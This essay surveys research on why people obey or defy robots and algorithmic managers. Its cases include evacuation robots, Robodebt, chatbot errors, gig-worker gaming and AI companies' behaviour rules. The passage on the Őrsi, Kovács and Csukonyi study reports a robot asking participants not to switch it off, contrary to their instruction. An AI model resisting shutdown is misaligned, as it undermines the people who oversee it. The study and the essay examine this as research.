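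Volunteers in earlier, simulated evacuations were less forgiving than those in the smoke experiment, and stopped trusting a robot once it made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a series of these simulations, in which people escaped from a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. Perhaps real smoke leaves people no time to remember that the robot got lost earlier, or perhaps following a robot along a corridor is easier than working out an alternative.

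Asking people whether they trusted a robot, as most researchers do, can't settle why they followed it, because people who have just followed one tend to say yes. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) instead showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked an open question about whether and why they would comply. In the fire scenario, 93% said they would follow a large robot with a head and arms, and 79% a small robot on wheels. Some mentioned the larger robot's broad shoulders, which made it look like a policeman. When the robot asked for their identity card, only 25% would have given it to the large one and 38% to the small one, which people found cute. So what looks like trust may be a response to the robot's size in one situation, and to its being too small to worry about in another.

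### Odd requests

Some instructions are so strange that a mistake seems the most likely explanation. In a Yale experiment published in 2011, a humanoid robot helped people move books around an office and then asked them to put some in the rubbish bin. People were more likely to do it when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on live video. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were generally more persuasive in person than on a screen.

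In a 2015 experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues, which Washburn and colleagues describe, a robot in a house asked visitors to pour orange juice on a plant, and 27 of 40 did. The robot had first malfunctioned in front of some visitors, steering badly and giving faulty answers. They noticed, but they complied about as often as the others. No visitor gave the robot's authority as a reason. They may have thought that the juice was part of the experiment, or that the plant's owner knew what the robot was doing.

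A robot's request can also conflict with a person's instruction. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, had 106 people work with a robot that they had been told to switch off at the end. The robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. People who felt more tension and discomfort were more likely to leave it on. Milgram's volunteers were also often miserable while they obeyed, but here the robot had no authority and was contradicting someone who did.

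#### Letting a robot into the dormitory

The people in the experiments described so far knew they were being studied. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested people who did not. The researchers parked a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories in the evening and had it ask people, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who did that. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented.

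| What the robot asked | People on their own who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

People on their own mostly ignored the plain robot, and many said they couldn't tell what it was for. A box of cookies gave it an apparent purpose, but gave no one a reason to think it was allowed inside. According to Harvard's engineering school, only one person considered whether the robot had authorisation. In one group, somebody asked whether it had a card to swipe. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

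In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and people helped it in 13 of those. They helped in about half of the other trials. Fear of a bomb is unlikely to have made people more helpful, and the difference may come from the interviews. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they'd had, but asked people who had refused why they refused, so helpers had more opportunity to mention bombs. Even so, in 13 trials people thought of a bomb, or said afterwards that they had, and still helped.

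The robot asked to be let in rather than ordering people to open the door, and a person might have been let in just as often. Booth and colleagues did not test a human for comparison, but they cite an American government test from 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People hold doors out of habit, so some of what the researchers call "overtrust" in robots may just be politeness.

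### The mushroom and the sausage

People over-comply in a different way when a robot is officially in charge. In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) had people cook two recipes with a robot arm on a pretend stove. For some, the robot was the supervisor, giving step-by-step instructions and handing over each ingredient. For the others, it was a subordinate that said it was still learning, and they had to ask for each ingredient by name. Once in every recipe, the robot handed over the wrong ingredient, such as a mushroom instead of sausage, while a monitor beside it showed the correct recipe.

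People cooked the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate. Four of the nine hadn't noticed the mistake, and one of these four said that the zucchini and the spinach looked alike. The other five remarked on the mistake but put the ingredient in the pot anyway. One of them asked, "What if it is wrong?", checked the recipe and carried on.

Karli and colleagues think the wish to obey authority overpowered these five people's own judgement. They also point out that the supervisor presented itself as an expert, so people may have assumed it had a reason for the mushroom. Somebody who has just asked for sausage by name is bound to notice a mushroom, so the subordinate's zero may be due more to people having asked for the ingredient than to its low rank. The mistake also had no real consequences, because the stove wasn't real and nobody was going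 to eat the food.

People followed the robot's mistakes 30% of the time on average, but eight of the nine errors came in the first recipe, when the robot swapped the ingredient without comment. More than half of the 15 people working under the supervisor cooked the wrong thing in that recipe. In the second, the robot said "Oops. I think I made a mistake" three seconds after the error, and only one person went ahead. By then everybody had also worked with the robot once and could have seen it go wrong, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the admission.

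### Robodebt

In a similar case outside the laboratory, the Australian government used an automated scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid to several hundred thousand people. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

The scheme compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with their yearly income in tax records. Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, which the tax records didn't show. So the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

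A man might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work, and calculate a debt from that. The method is right only for people whose income hardly changes, which is seldom true of people who claim benefits for part of a year.

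Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff who found a mismatch investigated it, often by getting pay records from the employer. Under the scheme, a letter asked recipients to confirm or correct the figures. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the system used the average. This reversed the burden of proof, since the law required the government to show that they owed the money. Some letters concerned income earned years earlier from employers that had since closed.

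People paid for several reasons. Many assumed that a government department with access to tax records must be right, and that they had made a mistake on a form years ago. The early letters didn't explain the averaging clearly, so even a careful reader might not see what to dispute. Private debt collectors pursued some people, and a 10% penalty could increase the debt. Others never decided to pay, because the government took the money out of their benefits or tax refunds. The total collected combines money from people who accepted the debt, money paid out of fear or exhaustion, and deductions that nobody could refuse, so it doesn't measure obedience.

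Some people objected successfully and had their debts cancelled. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have led to a public decision, but the department didn't appeal and kept using the method on everyone else.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. It then stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement under which the government repaid what it had collected, dropped the remaining debts and paid $112 million in compensation. The judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

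A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law, and that the cabinet approved the plan without knowing this. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Evidence from the commission strengthened the victims' case for compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

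Attributing all of this to automation bias would excuse too many people. The software worked as officials had designed it to, and some of them had reason to know that the method was unlawful. Any automation bias was in the people who received the letters and the officials who treated a calculated figure as a finding.

### Wrong answers from language models

A person can at least see what a mushroom looks like, but a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones and can include reasons.

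In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw unaltered suggestions. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to check its output. The comparison group had good AI help throughout, so the trial shows how much the wrong suggestions lowered scores, but not whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

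Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), of the Wharton business school, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did about 25 points better than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

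These were answers rather than orders, and nobody's job depended on accepting them. People would be under more pressure to comply with an AI supervisor's mistakes, but they would also show some of the resistance that people show to machines in charge. It is not known which effect is larger. The café in Stockholm suggests that it depends on the mistake. When Mona proposed cooking eggs in the high-speed oven, the baristas refused because they could foresee the result. In Raz's terms, this was a clear mistake. If Mona had wrongly told them that a cake contained no nuts, they would probably have repeated it to customers.

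### What helps people catch the mistake

Seeing a machine fail does less to stop people following it than one would expect. It put people off in the simulated evacuations, but not in the experiment with smoke or the one in the house with the orange juice. A failure seems to deter people most when it is obvious and happens as they are deciding whether to comply. In the Nevada library, the delivery robot sometimes stopped at an emergency exit and beeped, and nobody opened the door, though they may not have realised that the beeping was a request to do so. When the robot nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

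An apology or a promise can also lead people to trust a machine again just after it has misled them. Wagner's slides report this effect in simulations with hundreds of participants, provided the timing was right. In the cooking experiment, a promise to do better raised people's trust by about 9 points out of 100, and an explanation of the fault raised it by about 4. Only the explanation, that the robot confused foods of the same colour, would help people catch the next error.

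Asking people to justify their choices has better support. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But in the 1998 study of pilots, telling them they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who felt accountable did better, whether or not they had been told they were. It also matters which choices people have to justify. If the care home asks Maria to write a note only when she overrules the program, following it becomes the easier choice.

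Extra time can help too. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide for themselves first. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation, although they liked the most effective designs least. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done made them reject the chatbot's errors more often, but they still accepted more than half of them.

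Extra time helps only if people have something to check. Robodebt's victims had weeks to reply, and many spent them looking for payslips that no longer existed. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that people rely less on a wrong AI when its answers are easy to check. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and on hard mazes they caught more of its errors when it marked its route, because they could see where the line went through a wall. The five cooks who noticed the mushroom could also check easily, because the recipe was on the monitor. They needed something else, such as permission to stop.

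Centrelink could have given people an easy way to check its calculations by printing the income it had assumed for each fortnight. A man who had been out of work from January to June would have seen $1,000 listed for each fortnight in that period.

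## Defiance, and how its costs compare with those of over-compliance

Refusing a machine's order can be as serious a mistake as obeying one. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each had a cockpit system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend, and the two systems coordinate so that the planes move apart. The Russian crew's system told them to climb, but an air traffic controller had just told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo plane's crew followed their system and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

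The Russian crew had two conflicting orders, and the rules at the time were unclear about which to follow, so they weren't rebelling against a machine. International rules now require pilots to follow the system.

At work, people usually defy software more deliberately and with less at stake. They can refuse openly, slow down (as the people who renamed files for a robot did), feed the system misleading data, or agree among themselves to ignore it.

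### Tricks in the warehouse

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of how workers in Amazon's American warehouses deal with software that tracks them. It draws on three online communities of workers and interviews with 16 people from 16 warehouses. Handheld scanners record every item a worker handles, and the software turns the scans into an hourly "rate". Workers online said that new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, had to pick over 200 items an hour, and 420 at the busiest times of year. Workers who miss the rate can be fired.

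Workers had many ways to improve their figures. A picker who got a route with items far apart could log out, wait five minutes for the system to give the route to somebody else, and log back in for a better one. One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them all in one spot. Another, with ten copies of a book to put away, scanned one copy ten times and shelved them all together. Friends at neighbouring stations scanned items for each other during toilet breaks, because the system flags workers as idle after two or three minutes.

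Few of these people were refusing to work. Cheon and Erickson compare the warehouse workers' tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described among factory machinists, who made dull jobs bearable by racing to beat their quotas and so produced more for the company. Most of these tricks also keep rates high, so they think Amazon is unlikely to stop them.

The tricks aren't harmless to everyone, though. Somebody else has to walk the route that the picker dodged, and that person's rate will suffer.

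The software also made mistakes, such as counting a stopped conveyor belt against the workers beside it. Only a manager could correct the record, so although the software was neutral, it helped to be liked by managers when something went wrong. One worker whom the system had wrongly recorded as taking an hour's break got out of trouble because she was on good terms with her managers. She thought that others might not have got out of it.

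These interviews show which tricks exist but not how common they are. Many workers refused to take part because they suspected Cheon worked for Amazon or because they had signed confidentiality agreements, so those who did talk may have been bolder than most.

### Drivers, couriers and the other side of the screen

Ride-hailing drivers have more room to refuse than warehouse workers, since they can turn down a trip or switch off the app. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers, draws on about 980,000 posts from a drivers' forum, 22 interviews with 18 drivers, and a discussion with a panel of 15. It identifies three strategies. Drivers self-optimise by looking for advantages within the system, distance themselves by depending on it less (for example, by working for several platforms), and confront the company through complaints, protests or lawsuits.

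Self-optimising ranges from shrewd to dishonest. Some drivers declined trips they didn't want. One explained how to get unlimited use of a filter that Uber limited to two uses a day, by switching it off minutes before reaching the destination. Another threatened to release an app that would fake a long route while the driver took a short one. A third advised hiding from a passenger for five minutes to collect the cancellation fee.

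Such strategies can stop working, as they did for one Uber driver. He didn't mind the app hiding passengers' destinations until Uber cut fares. Other drivers were still making money, but they shared their methods only in private groups because they believed the companies read the forums. He learned to predict where surge pricing (higher fares when drivers are scarce) would start, and to switch on his app there. He earned decent money this way until Uber changed the system, and when he couldn't find another trick, he quit.

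Drivers have also tried to create the scarcity themselves. The University of Warwick describes an earlier study by Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and colleagues, who interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 forum posts. One driver urged others to "stay logged off until surge". If enough of them do, passengers pay more for the same ride, so this kind of defiance hurts people who had no part in setting the fares.

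Resistance may be less common than these studies suggest. The Uber study included only forum posts that contained a word about the app's management and a word such as "strike" or "lawsuit", and recruited some interviewees through drivers' campaign groups. In *The Making of the Good Bad Job*, based on seven years of research on ride-hailing, Lindsey Cameron found that many drivers liked the work and felt that it gave them choices. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, she adds that these choices also benefit the company. A driver who declines several rides in a row to push up the price feels in control, but she is still online, which is one of the company's main aims.

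#### What the platforms do about it

In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers distinguished between gaming, fraud and strikes, and their companies had learned to limit all three.

Some couriers kept rejecting an order because the system raised the fee each time, so one platform capped the fee at £45. Others marked meals as delivered and kept them. The same platform introduced a two-digit code to confirm each handover, and a manager said the problem then fell from about 2% of orders to about 0.2%. Honest couriers now spend extra time collecting codes. Dasgupta and colleagues write that workers who exploit a gap unwittingly contribute to their own control.

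Courier strikes did little damage. One manager put the cost of a strike just before Valentine's Day at "like 13k", which he called "peanuts". When couriers log off together, the software can hide some restaurants from customers so that fewer orders go undelivered. Managers worried more about newspapers and investors. During strikes, one company stopped updating its software in case an unrelated fault made the couriers look powerful.

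The managers had reason to play strikes down, and only 9 of the 73 people who accepted the researchers' LinkedIn connection requests agreed to an interview. Still, one manager said that no automated system could fix a strike, and that the company had to find out why the couriers had stopped working. When a courier fakes his location, by contrast, the company learns only that its location check is weak. Martin Adam, a co-author of the Uber study, similarly argues in the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* that complaints can reveal bad rules and design flaws, so platforms should explain changes and give workers a real way to object.

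Open refusal still seems to be rare. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, attributes gig workers' low rate of organising partly to management by algorithm. Adam warns against reading silence as consent, since workers need knowledge, other sources of income or allies before they can resist. Complaint counts will therefore underrepresent the workers who can't afford to lose the work.

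### Ignoring a robot's punishments

Jois and Wagner (2021), in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, measured defiance in a laboratory. Forty people each wore a plywood exoskeleton strapped to their shoulders and arms and sorted coloured chips into five containers. They earned a $3 bonus for sorting 40 chips in two minutes. The labels spelled the name of one colour in ink of another, and the rule for whether to follow the word or the ink kept changing.

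When a participant made a mistake or worked too slowly, a recorded voice said "Stop now!" and explained the offence, and the participant was supposed to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the exoskeleton also locked the participant's arms. For half of the participants, the robot ran by itself and spoke in a synthetic voice. For the others, the experimenter pressed a button only when the software called for a punishment, and the recording was in the experimenter's voice.

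People complied with every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds under the experimenter and in 21 of 40 under the robot. Jois and Wagner think people may have felt less social pressure from the robot or may not have respected its authority. The researchers hadn't expected anybody to disobey, so they planned this analysis only after seeing the results.

The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the test treats the 80 rounds as independent even though each person played two. Of the 40 people, 31 either obeyed fully in both rounds or in neither. A rough correction for this raises the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

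Participants also had a good reason to ignore the punishments. Sorting 40 chips in two minutes means one every three seconds, so each ten-second stop took up the time needed to sort about three chips. Some said afterwards that they had carried on because they wanted the bonus, and a few had taken the spoken order as a warning. The bonus was the same with the robot and the experimenter, so it can't explain the gap between them, but people may have needed less of an excuse to ignore the robot.

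Some of the punishments were also undeserved, because the sensors misread about one chip in 40. Someone who kept sorting after such an error was refusing a mistaken order, but the count of disobedient rounds doesn't distinguish that person from someone who had sorted badly and wanted the money.

In an earlier chapter, *Castigation by Robot*, Wagner and Jois argue that robots in positions of authority will need to be able to punish people who break the rules. Their experiment suggests that a punishment that depends on the offender's cooperation won't work well if people don't take the punisher seriously. A delivery platform avoids this problem by blocking the courier's account.

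### Disobeying because someone gave an order

People sometimes resist an order mainly because they dislike being ordered. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named this psychological reactance. In his theory, people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to restore that freedom when somebody threatens it. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn against whoever made the threat. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters to them and when the threat is heavy-handed.

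In 1976, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs in university toilets. Some signs said "Do NOT write on the walls!" and others asked people politely not to. Some carried the name of the university's chief of security, and others carried a groundskeeper's name. The stern wording attracted more graffiti, and so did the security chief's name.

Reactance may be one reason making a machine more human-like doesn't reliably make people obey it. In a 2011 experiment, Maaike Roubroeks, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden gave people advice about saving energy, as text alone or with a picture or film of a robot. People showed more reactance when the wording was forceful, and also when the robot was more lifelike. This fits Pitardi's finding that people followed a sign more readily than a robot, since a sign can't boss them around.

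Reactance is a poor guide to which orders to refuse, because it depends on how an order sounds. A carer who resents the turning program's tone might ignore it even when it is right about a pressure sore. She might also follow a harmful instruction that was politely worded, like the message telling HR officers to cut a single parent's pay.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Refusing a good order and obeying a bad one both cost something, and a simple formula shows how to compare them. Let p be the chance that a directive is sound, meaning that people ought to follow it. Let a be the share of people who follow sound directives, and b the share who follow unsound ones. Refusing a sound directive costs D, and obeying an unsound one costs C. The expected loss per directive is

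p(1 − a)D + (1 − p)bC

The first term is the loss from defiance, when the directive is sound but a share 1 − a of people refuse it. The second is the loss from over-compliance.

Suppose that 95% of a program's orders are sound, that obeying an unsound one does 30 times as much harm as refusing a sound one, and that three-quarters of people obey whichever kind they get. Then p = 0.95, D = 1, C = 30 and a = b = 0.75, and the loss is

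0.95 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.75 × 30 = 0.24 + 1.13 ≈ 1.36

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace. In this example, over-compliance causes most of the loss even though only one order in twenty is bad.

Making people more obedient in general raises both a and b. If both rise by t, the loss changes by t[(1 − p)C − pD], so it falls only if pD is greater than (1 − p)C. In this example pD is 0.95 and (1 − p)C is 1.5, so more obedience increases the loss. People would lose 0.95 if they refused every order and 1.5 if they obeyed every order.

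Lowering b alone reduces the loss whenever some orders are unsound and obeying them does harm. If people still follow 75% of sound orders but only 25% of unsound ones, the loss in the example falls from 1.36 to 0.61.

| Costs (p = 0.95 throughout) | Loss when a = b = 0.75 | Loss when both rise to 0.95 | Loss when only b changes, to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a bad order is very costly (D = 1, C = 30) | 1.36 | 1.47 | 0.61 |
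| Either mistake is cheap (D = 1, C = 1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Either mistake could be fatal (D = 30, C = 30) | 8.25 | 2.85 | 7.50 |

The bottom row resembles an evacuation, where hesitating may be as deadly as going the wrong way. If the guide is right 19 times out of 20, getting more people to follow it saves far more lives than teaching them to spot its mistakes. This is another reason not to be too hard on the people who followed a robot through the smoke, although a robot that has just got lost may be less reliable than that. The pilots above Überlingen also had only seconds to act and no way to check who was right.

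The middle row covers much of ordinary work, such as which shelf to stack first. Defiance there mostly wastes time.

Training people to question orders will probably make them refuse some good ones too. The training is still worthwhile as long as the fall in a is less than (1 − p)C/pD times the fall in b. With the costs in the top row, that ratio is about 1.6, so the training can be worthwhile even if refusals rise by more percentage points for good orders than for bad ones. With the costs in the middle row, it is about 0.05, and questioning is rarely worthwhile.

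#### What the formula leaves out

The costs of defiance and over-compliance often fall on different people. If a delivery app sends a rider up an icy hill, refusing means a late meal for the company, but obeying could mean a broken wrist for the rider. A company that counts only its own losses will set C too low and conclude that its riders are too disobedient.

The chance that an order is sound, p, also depends on how people respond to orders. A company whose staff obey everything has little reason to check its software's orders, while open refusals show it which orders to fix. So a refusal that wastes time today can raise p later. A picker who games the route system instead of openly refusing doesn't help the company learn why the routes are bad.

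The formula also counts orders one at a time, but a program can send the same bad order to thousands of people at once. Robodebt's mistakes together did far more damage than a few careless officials could have.

Few experiments measure both how often people follow sound orders and how often they follow unsound ones. Studies of AI supervisors suggest that people discount an AI's cruel and kind instructions alike, so putting an AI in charge may reduce both kinds of compliance. Whether that is good or bad depends on how often the orders are unsound, and on how the harm from defying a sound order compares with the harm from obeying an unsound one. An employer therefore needs more than a finding that people "resist AI" to decide whether to do anything about it.

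### Helping people refuse the right orders

A machine that helps people judge its orders widens the gap between a and b. Many features that make a machine persuasive raise both a and b.

A uniform can make people more likely to obey an order without making the order more sensible. In 1974 the psychologist Leonard Bickman had men stop pedestrians in Brooklyn and give them odd orders, such as to pick up a paper bag or give a stranger a coin for a parking meter. People obeyed a man dressed as a guard about twice as often as a man in ordinary clothes.

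Tone can have a similar effect. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* reviews experiments in which people complied more when a robot used negative rather than positive language, threats rather than rewards, or emotion rather than logic. Jois and Wagner describe a robot that approached people who were using their phones while walking, and more of them complied when it approached the way a security guard approaches a rule-breaker. A stern tone would help people judge an order only if the machine kept it for serious matters. Making robots look human has had mixed effects on compliance, and there is no reason to think it helps anyone recognise a mistake.

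Reasons can help, but only if people consider them. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none (24% for both), while claiming to be in a rush raised agreement to 42%. People seem to weigh a reason when the request is more of an inconvenience. A program that attaches a plausible sentence to every small order may get more obedience without more thought.

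A useful reason includes a fact that the recipient can check. "Turn Mr Hale onto his left side, because he has been on his right for three hours" lets Maria check how long he has been on that side. Stating the program's limits can also help her check the order. If the program adds that it has no information about injuries, she knows to look at the card above the bed.

Making it easy to object may help most. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before somebody stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. The experiments differ in more than one way, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing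 the drug and how much from having someone to ask, but an employer can provide both.

Objections must also be able to change the outcome. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron tells companies to keep a human involved, give workers an appeals process, and design around the worst thing that could happen to the most marginalised worker.

Machines can also say when they are unsure. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

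This works only if the program marks unsound orders as uncertain more often than sound ones. Suppose people follow 75% of ordinary orders and 25% of those marked as uncertain. If the program marks 80% of its unsound orders and 10% of its sound ones, a becomes 0.70 and b becomes 0.35. With the costs in the first example, the loss falls from 1.36 to 0.81. If it marks 10% of orders at random, a and b both become 0.70 and the loss falls only to about 1.3. An employer would therefore need to check whether the orders the program marks as uncertain are the ones it gets wrong.

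### Published rules for AI companies' models

Companies that build language models have published rules on how those models may influence people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules in October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

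Both values are reasons to favour the features that help people tell good orders from bad ones. An earlier version (2025) of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also committed the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

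Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about persuasion. It says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should treat that as a warning sign. The constitution also says Claude should protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, partly because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could add up.

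It also forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Luna, which runs on Claude, told applicants for jobs at the San Francisco shop that it was an AI if they asked, but that didn't help applicants who didn't think to ask.

The law sets a looser limit. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A scheduling program that nags would probably fall well short of that.

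These documents mostly describe a model that takes instructions from the person it is talking to, but a manager program gives instructions to people. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the most weight to instructions from Anthropic, then from "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude), then from users. It should be honest and considerate towards everyone else, but treat their instructions as information.

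If the care home ran its rota on Claude, the home would be the operator, but Maria might be a user or someone outside the list. As a user, she could expect Claude to act on her reasonable requests within the home's limits, but as an outsider she could only hope that it found her objection convincing. The home could settle this by listing, in its instructions to Claude, the objections that require it to withdraw an order until the deputy manager has looked at it.
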